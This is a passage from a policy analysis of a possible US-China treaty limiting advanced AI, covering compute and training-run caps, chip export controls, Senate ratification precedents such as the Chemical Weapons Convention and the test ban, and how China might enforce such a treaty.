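American officials treat the country's lead in AI as something to protect in any talks. Bessent has said that talks with China are possible because the United States is "in the lead". If he is right, a treaty that erased the lead would remove China's reason for entering talks. After Shenzhen, he also called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Reciprocity on these terms means that both countries report incidents and keep humans in charge of weapons, while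 the United States stays ahead.

Chinese officials talk more about who sets the rules than about who is ahead. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, made the point most sharply in May. Cai supported exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined by itself. Cai's views are not the government's, but they fit Xi's call in July for shared rules and technical standards. They suggest that China would reject an inspection system based on American tests, even if it applied to both countries.

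China makes exceptions to its own idea of fairness when they suit it. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three signed a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. The declaration did not commit them to reduce their arsenals. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) explain in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Applied to chips, that argument would rule out a cap that required China to cut its holdings, or a ratio that kept it permanently behind, but not a common cap set above its present holdings.

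### An inequality that exists already

Export controls on chips already limit the two countries unequally, and China never agreed to them. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power.

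China objects that the controls constrain its companies. Neither government's account of the summits links the controls to the AI dialogue, and Brookings lists that link among the questions the two sides have yet to settle.

The treaty could leave export controls on chips in place. Suppose it capped each country at 300 units of compute, with the leader starting at 1,000 and the follower at 200. The leader would cut to 300. The follower would have a legal right to another 100 units but might be unable to buy or make them, so the leader would keep one and a half times as much compute under a rule that looked equal. China would surely notice this disparity. A cap on the size of training runs would be more compatible with the controls, because it wouldn't entitle either country to any number of chips.

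A treaty could also confirm the controls, either by fixing a ratio close to the one they produce or by recognising each state's right to refuse exports. China would then be agreeing by treaty to an American policy that it disputes. This option conflicts most with the language of respect and equal footing, and is probably the one China is least likely to sign.

Trading away the controls looks more promising. China could give the United States things it wants, such as a register of Chinese chips and access for inspectors, and China wants better chips. Suppose the leader sold the follower a million H200s in exchange for a full register. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the follower's computing power would rise from 200 units to 300. If the deal then collapsed, the follower could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 93 hours instead of 140, and the leader's head start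 would shrink from 112 hours to 65.

The follower could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, so the leader would do better to offer rented computing power in monitored data centres abroad, which it could cut off if the follower cheated. The November restrictions took away this kind of access. The follower might still insist on owning at least part of what it was promised, because it could worry about being cut off during an unrelated quarrel.

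The H200 may also be worth less in a bargain than it seems. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" from China, which is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China won't buy the chips it is already allowed to buy, it will not give up much for permission to buy more. Washington would have to offer something better, and the value of any offer will fall as Chinese chips improve.

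### The companies and the British proposal

The heads of the leading American companies have asked for more caution than their government has, but they have not agreed to stop. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to announce a precautionary slowdown. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) notes that he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Sam Altman slowed development at OpenAI that month and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." OpenAI also called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, which is close to what Trump and Xi agreed to a few days later.

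In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. One such delay would not erase the American lead over Chinese models, which is four to eight months. But if every leading American company did the same and Chinese developers carried on, three such delays would use up a four-month lead. Amodei's fear of Chinese companies therefore limits how long a slowdown without China can last, and gives American companies a reason to want an agreement that also binds their Chinese rivals. It could equally lead them to ask for tighter chip controls, which would give them more time without requiring China's consent. Amodei's 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies relied on such controls.

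On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain would pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

The first two of these resemble statements that the United States and China have already made to each other. Independent checks would go further, since neither country has agreed to let outsiders examine its models. The Compact would also bring in India, Brazil and the other G20 members, which have had no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Trump's objection to global regulation is an obstacle. Britain might get around it by asking for principles that each government applies at home, though such principles would not stop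 anyone from building a dangerous system.

### Which designs these positions leave open

Based on what the two governments have said, the easiest treaty to write would be a ban on certain uses of AI. Both could accept the same obligation not to let an AI system launch a major military operation or a nuclear weapon by itself. But like any ban on uses, it would do little to prevent loss of control, and inspectors would struggle to confirm that a human had really made the decision.

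Advance notice of large training runs would be a natural extension of the incident channel. In MIRI's gradual approach, it comes just before bargaining over verifiable limits. A country might disclose only that a company will begin a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP in March. Such notice would not restrict training, so it would be compatible with Trump's opposition to curbs, but the leading country would reveal more about its plans than it learned. The United States would also have to make its voluntary reporting compulsory.

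Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors could lead to a stronger commitment, in which both countries promise not to let anyone publish the weights of a model that passes an agreed test of hacking or biological skill. The promise would be identical, but it would mostly restrict China, whose companies publish far more of their best models. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, and Cai warned against using security as a pretext for restricting open models. China would want something in return, most obviously better access to chips. Each country would then give up a policy that the other dislikes, which makes this the most plausible exchange of unequal concessions that their present positions allow.

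The United States and China seem unable to agree on a common cap on chips while the American president wants to stay ahead, or on an explicit ratio while China insists on an equal footing. Trump also opposes a common cap on training runs. But that cap would let the United States keep its chips and give China the same legal limit as its rival, so if both governments became more frightened of what they were building, they would have to change fewer of their stated positions to accept it.

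The positions are less clear on who would run such a treaty. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued that only China and the United States could drive the world towards an effective framework. That view fits MIRI's two-member Executive Council. In the same week, Cai argued that AI governance must not become a closed club and must include developing countries. China has long presented itself as their champion, and would find it awkward to explain to India or Brazil why it had accepted a veto that they could not have.

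## Getting the treaty ratified

China's leaders might find such a treaty awkward to defend to India or Brazil, but they would have little trouble getting it approved at home. An American president would have more difficulty, because the US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. When all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty that everyone else has accepted.

### From signature to consent

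In the United States, the president first sends a signed treaty to the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, which can recommend it, oppose it or ignore it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty stays before the Senate when a new Congress begins, so it can wait there for decades. If the committee sends it on, the full Senate debates a resolution of ratification, to which senators can attach conditions. The resolution needs a two-thirds vote to pass, but senators can add or remove a condition by simple majority. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) says the president must accept the conditions to ratify the treaty. Fifty-one senators could therefore block an AI treaty by attaching a condition that China would never meet.

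In China, the Foreign Ministry sends the treaty to the State Council, the country's cabinet, which passes it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The Standing Committee has about 175 members, meets roughly every two months and decides by simple majority. The Communist Party's leaders make the real decision before China signs, because the Standing Committee almost never refuses what they want. They can also delay ratifying a signed treaty by leaving it with the legislature. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and later sent it to the National People's Congress, which has still not approved it, probably because the United States has not ratified it either.

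The American rule gives American negotiators some leverage, because they can truthfully tell their Chinese counterparts that the Senate would reject a proposal. A Chinese negotiator who said the same about the Standing Committee would not be believed. But the rule also makes American promises less reliable, since the Senate could vote the treaty down after China had made concessions and signed.

### Ways around the Senate

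Mulligan reports estimates that more than 90% of American agreements with other countries are executive agreements, which the president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. A sole executive agreement relies on the president's own constitutional powers, while a congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, relies on a law passed by both houses of Congress.

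| Form of agreement | Who must approve it in Washington | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding statement | The president | The president, at any time |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Any later president |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority of each house, with 60 senators usually needed to end debate | A later president can probably leave, but only Congress can repeal the law |
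| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | In practice, a later president |

A president could probably use a sole executive agreement, which does not need Congress's approval, to promise that humans will stay in charge of nuclear weapons, because the president already commands the armed forces. Such an agreement would be much less useful for capping training runs. The president could not make Google cancel a run without a law giving the government that power, and Congress has not passed one.

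The U.S. Code also forbids using any existing law to limit American "armaments" in "a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation. Whether this covers AI is debatable. A data centre that serves schools is not an armament in any ordinary sense, but a model that plans air strikes might be.

A law passed by both houses would solve both problems. Congress set a precedent in 1972, when it approved the first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles by joint resolution. Mulligan notes that some scholars still think arms control agreements must go to the Senate as treaties, and no court has settled the question. Senators who opposed an AI agreement would argue that the president was evading them.

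Agreements made without the Senate are easy to reverse. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. But Senate consent does not give much protection either. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States was leaving the UN's 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously. The administration did not consult the Senate (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). Courts refused to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan or whether President Bush could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The legal scholar Harold Koh argues that leaving a treaty should require the same approval as joining it, but no court has adopted this rule.

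An ordinary law might bind the United States more firmly than a treaty. If Congress made it a crime to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a president who left the treaty would still need Congress to repeal the law. The president could decline to enforce it in the meantime, but companies that relied on this would risk prosecution under the next president. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for such a law before China dismantled anything.

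### How the Chemical Weapons Convention got 74 votes

The Senate's consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a president can get a treaty with equal obligations and intrusive inspections through a Senate run by the other party. The United States negotiated the Convention under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush and signed it in January 1993. Republicans took control of the Senate two years later. In September 1996, President Clinton called off a vote on the treaty after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against it.

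Clinton tried again after he was re-elected. In January 1997, he and the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, set up talks with the treaty's critics. According to documents collected in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997), the White House spent 30 hours over eight meetings with senators whom Lott had chosen. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, and its Republican chairman, Jesse Helms, then led another ten meetings totalling about 28 hours. By 17 April they had agreed on 28 conditions.

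The conditions bound the president without changing the treaty, so no other government had to approve them. Several of them gave the United States protections that the treaty's text did not:

- American officials would have to get a search warrant before inspectors could enter a site whose owner refused them.
- No chemical sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory.
- The president had to confirm that the treaty would not weaken American controls on chemical exports.
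- The United States would not let Russia make its own ratification depend on American money.

The Senate would probably want similar conditions on an AI treaty. A rule that no model or code could leave American territory would prevent inspectors from repeating parts of a training run in a neutral data centre. China could then impose the same rule, and both countries would lose one of the better ways to find out how the other was using its chips. Requiring a search warrant could also delay inspections, which MIRI's draft allows at 24 hours' notice. Senators are also unlikely to pay China to switch off its chips, given that they would not let Russia bargain for help with destroying its chemical weapons.

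Two other conditions are more encouraging. They required the president to submit any amendment of the Convention to the Senate, but only to notify and consult Congress about a proposed addition to the Convention's lists of chemicals. If an AI treaty put its FLOP thresholds in a technical annex, the Senate might let the parties lower them without a new two-thirds vote each time.

Helms also wanted to abolish several foreign affairs agencies, as he had long tried to do, and he had the power to keep the Convention in his committee. On 18 April, the day after the agreement to hold a vote, Clinton announced that he would merge two of the agencies into the State Department. One was the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had helped negotiate the Convention. Helms still opposed the treaty, but he let it leave his committee. The Congressional Record (1997) shows that the Senate took it up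 on 23 April, after discharging the committee without the usual recommendation.

The two sides left five disputed conditions to the full Senate, which removed them all. One would have made the United States wait to ratify until Russia had, and another until countries such as Iran, Libya and North Korea had. These two conditions would have let the treaty's opponents keep the United States out indefinitely while appearing to support the ban.

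The chemical industry's support made it hard to argue that the treaty was bad for business. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main trade body, had advised the negotiators on inspections. Its members did not make chemical weapons, so the ban cost them little, but if the United States had stayed out, they would have faced the Convention's restrictions on trade with non-parties. The ratification conditions also helped protect their secrets. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*, the United States might withhold half of its yearly contribution if someone at the OPCW leaked an American company's confidential information and caused losses.

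Senators also had a deadline, because enough other countries had ratified the Convention for it to take effect on 29 April with or without the United States. If the Senate had waited, the United States would have had no part in setting up the organisation that would inspect American factories. The Independent reported that supporters warned the country would be left outside the treaty with Libya and Iraq.

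On the day of the vote, 24 April 1997, Clinton wrote to Lott that he would be prepared to withdraw from the Convention if other members used it to spread chemical weapons or to undermine American defences against them. According to The Independent, this letter won Lott over. The Senate approved the Convention that evening by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*).

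### Why the test ban failed

Two and a half years later, on 13 October 1999, the same Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Only four Republicans voted for it.

Helms had kept the test ban in his committee for two years. When Democrats demanded action, Lott offered them a vote at less than two weeks' notice, and they accepted before they had the votes to win. That left no time for anything like the sixty hours of bargaining over chemical weapons. By the time Clinton and 62 senators asked for a delay, a group of Republicans who wanted to defeat the treaty could block the delay.

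The Senate also faced no deadline, because the test ban could not take effect until India, Pakistan and North Korea ratified it, and none of them had signed it. A no vote therefore did not leave the United States outside a treaty in force.

Opponents of the test ban also had serious objections. They doubted that monitors could detect very small nuclear tests and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them. Unlike the ban on chemical weapons, the test ban restricted an arsenal that the United States meant to keep. A ban on advanced AI would resemble the test ban in this respect.

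The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, although polls that year found that around four in five Americans supported it. Few of those supporters were likely to vote against a senator for opposing it.

### Which inequalities the Senate rejects

The missile limits that Congress approved in 1972 came from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). For five years, they allowed the Soviet Union as many as 2,358 long-range missiles on land and in submarines, and the United States 1,710. The deal was less one-sided than it looked because it left out bombers, of which the United States had more, and did not count warheads, at a time when American missiles were starting to carry several each.

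Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, objected to the totals anyway. His amendment to the resolution asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The next agreement, SALT II, gave both countries the same overall total. President Carter signed it in 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan he asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never voted on it.

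The Senate took a similar position on climate change. In July 1997, a few months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate cuts in greenhouse gases, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed signing any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions unless it also set limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol set no emission limits for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

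Senators have objected much less to unequal terms that favoured the United States or did not threaten it. In 1922, only one senator voted against the naval treaty that set Japan's limit at three fifths of the American one. In 1969, the Senate voted 83 to 15 to approve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the United States keep its nuclear weapons. In 1988, it approved the Montreal Protocol with no votes against, even though the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

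By 2022, senators had become less generous towards China. They approved the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants by 69 votes to 27, but first voted 96 to 0 to declare that China was not a developing country and should not be treated as one. They accepted a later timetable for poor countries in general but objected to giving it to their main rival. An AI treaty that offered China a grace period would face the same objection.

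The table applies Jackson's test and the timing test in the Byrd-Hagel resolution to the main treaty designs. The last column shows whether China would be satisfied with its own limits if it applied Jackson's test to them.

| Design | American limit at least as high as China's? | China bound in the same period? | Chinese limit at least as high as America's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cap on chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
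| Common cap on training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips in a ratio of 5 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common cap, with three extra years for China | Not during those years | No | Yes |

A common cap on chips passes all three tests. The leader would have to retire 90% of its chips in the example used earlier, but Jackson asked for equal limits rather than equal cuts. The cap would probably fail the Byrd-Hagel resolution's other test, on economic harm, because it would idle American chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A cap on training runs would do better on that test because companies could keep their chips and sell the use of existing models.

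A treaty that favoured the United States would therefore remove one of the Senate's usual objections, but not the others. Senators who thought China would cheat might reject a 5 to 1 ratio as readily as a common cap, and some would oppose any limit on American companies. Senators could also stretch Jackson's argument to oppose such a treaty. He focused on missile totals and gave less weight to American bombers, and a senator today could likewise ignore the American lead in chips and complain that China had more engineers or cheaper electricity.

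The ratio would be a serious problem in Beijing. Chinese schools teach that foreign powers imposed a series of "unequal treaties" on China after it lost the First Opium War in 1842, and that the Communist Party ended this humiliation. A text that permanently gave China one fifth of the American limit would be easy to describe as another unequal treaty. China has no equivalent of Senator Jackson who could force the issue into the open, so the objection would come earlier, and China's leaders would probably refuse to sign.

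Chinese leaders might still accept an unequal ratio if they expected to do worse without one, as Japan's delegate did in 1922. A cap on training runs alone would be easier to defend in both countries, because an American president could truthfully tell the Senate that the United States was keeping its advantage in chips, and Chinese leaders could truthfully tell their public that the rules were equal.

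### How many ratifications before the treaty takes effect?

Drafters also have to decide which ratifications will bring the treaty into force. Earlier treaties used very different formulas.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from adoption or opening for signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 20 months |
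| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 parties that together used two thirds of the controlled chemicals | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states, followed by a 180-day wait | 51 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |

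The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect, so no single country could block it. This put pressure on the US Senate, because once the 65th state ratified in October 1996, the date the Convention would take effect was known. The same rule would suit an AI treaty poorly, because the treaty could take effect without the United States or China. It would then bind dozens of countries with few advanced chips while the two leading developers continued their work.

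The test ban's formula has the opposite fault, because it gives each of the 44 countries a veto in order to make every country with significant nuclear technology take part. India objected strongly to being named and refused to sign. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023. Requiring many ratifications is risky even when each state is likely to ratify. If each named state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, there would be about a 90% chance that two would both ratify, but only about a 10% chance that all 44 would.

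A formula based on shares would not work well either. Suppose the United States had 1,000 of the world's 1,300 units of compute and China had 200. If the treaty took effect once states with two thirds of the total had ratified it, the United States could bring it into force alone and be bound while China stayed out. The Kyoto formula gave Russia leverage. Once the United States refused to ratify, the remaining countries could not reach 55% without Russia, which used its position to get European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

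The simplest solution is to require only the United States and China to ratify before the treaty takes effect. Other states could join at any time, but none could hold up the treaty. The United States and China could still each wait for the other, as they have with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A fixed target date would help. The Montreal Protocol was due to take effect on 1 January 1989 if enough countries had ratified it by then, and it did.

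The United States and China could also ratify the treaty together. They ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day, though they may not have planned to. China's Standing Committee approved the Convention in December 1996, but China did not formally ratify it until 25 April 1997, the day after the US Senate's vote, when the United States also ratified.

Delay in ratification would do more damage to an AI treaty than it did to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US Senate voted on that convention 51 months after the United States signed it. If the compute needed for a given level of capability kept halving every eight months, a fixed training cap in an AI treaty would loosen about 85-fold in that time. The Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in less than six months, but even a delay that short would loosen a cap by more than half. The treaty text should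 therefore make the cap start falling from the day of signature, so that it still serves its purpose when the Senate votes.

### The Senate that takes office in January

Democrats will control the new Senate with 54 to 56 seats. They held 47 before the November 2026 elections and gained seven, with Alaska and Mississippi still too close to call the next morning (Stanton and Bickerton (2026), in *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). If every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would still need 11 to 13 Republican votes. A congressional-executive agreement would need only four to six Republican votes to end debate, plus a majority in the House.

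Thirteen Republicans voted for New START in 2010, so that number is not out of reach. Democratic control of the Senate also makes a hostile committee chairman like Helms less likely to block a treaty. But only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, and Trump, who opposes limits that would hold American AI back, is due to remain in office until January 2029. The Senate may therefore have no treaty to consider before then.

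If Trump did change his mind, he might find ratification easier than a Democrat would. All 26 senators who voted against the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a Democratic president had submitted, were Republicans. Under Republican presidents, Senates with Democratic majorities approved the Biological Weapons Convention by 90 votes to 0 in 1974 (Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*) and the intermediate-range missile treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. Republican senators would find it harder to accuse a Republican president of giving in to China, and many Democrats have already asked for an agreement.

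In September 2026, 17 senators wrote to Trump before Xi's visit to Washington. They asked for a formal agreement on how both countries develop, test and use AI, with "technological verification" that each was complying (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), all 17 were Democrats.

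The most ambitious proposal in Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says the bill would also require the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence.

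The bill is close to the domestic law a treaty would need, but it would stop American companies before China had agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to that. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

Support for staying ahead of China is more bipartisan. Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution that supports American dominance in AI and praises efforts to keep advanced chips from China. One more senator from each party cosponsored it (WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*). A bill on AI chip exports from Jim Banks, a Republican, has three Democratic cosponsors, including Elizabeth Warren (Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH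 Act*, 2026).

To win both groups' votes, a president would have to present the treaty as compatible with American leadership, which would be easiest if it capped training runs and left export controls alone. Otherwise, the Coons-Cotton resolution could serve as a warning to negotiators about what the Senate would refuse, as the Byrd-Hagel resolution did. Neither the Coons-Cotton resolution nor the Sanders-Casar bill has passed, so both will expire when the new Congress begins in January, and the resolution would have to be reintroduced first.

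Polls suggest that the public would accept limits. Besides the poll in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait, Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. About 60% supported a six-month pause that year. But these polls did not ask people to choose between a treaty and the American lead over China. Opponents would present that choice in television advertisements, and support might then be much lower.

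The AI industry has more to lose than chemical companies did in 1997. A chemical company could support a ban on nerve gas and still sell plastics, but a ban on training more capable models threatens the main business plan of a company whose investors expect them. Political groups focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

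Still, companies that have already slowed down have some reason to want a treaty, especially if it protected their secrets and preserved their access to foreign customers, as the chemical companies' treaty did for them. If even one or two of the three leading American developers supported the treaty, senators would find it harder to argue that it would ruin the industry.

### Keeping the promise in China

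China could ratify an AI treaty within months and still struggle to enforce it. It could struggle, for example, to enforce the 20-year halt to superintelligence development proposed in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. The plan relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians to license large models, shut down dangerous projects and prosecute offenders.

China does not have regulators of that kind. The Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry, which share much of the work of regulating AI, follow the priorities of the state and the Party. They tend to enforce rules in bursts, when the leadership calls for a campaign. These agencies would find it hard to stop a company's training run if the leadership wanted the company to succeed.

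Provincial governments could also obstruct the treaty, because officials gain from local growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a successful AI company might warn the company of an inspection or delay it.

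Companies might evade the rules without government help. A developer could train several models below the legal limit and merge them into a more capable one, while its records showed that each run was legal. This could happen in any country, but Chinese technology companies face intense competition and often have weak internal checks. The shopping company Pinduoduo, for example, released an app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data, and nobody inside the company stopped it.

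China may still be able to keep a technical agreement. Its civil nuclear industry has a good safety record under regulators that belong to Party-led ministries and work with the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could follow that example by requiring competent regulators and direct access for foreign inspectors, without asking China to create an independent agency, which its political system would not tolerate. Central inspection teams could deal with uncooperative provinces, and Party committees inside large companies could report violations. All of these measures would work only while the leadership wanted to comply.

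Chinese negotiators could raise their own doubts about enforcement in the United States. An American company could ask a court to suspend the rules, and a new president could stop prosecuting violations or leave the treaty. China would therefore have as much reason to want inspectors at data centres in Virginia as the United States would in Guizhou.
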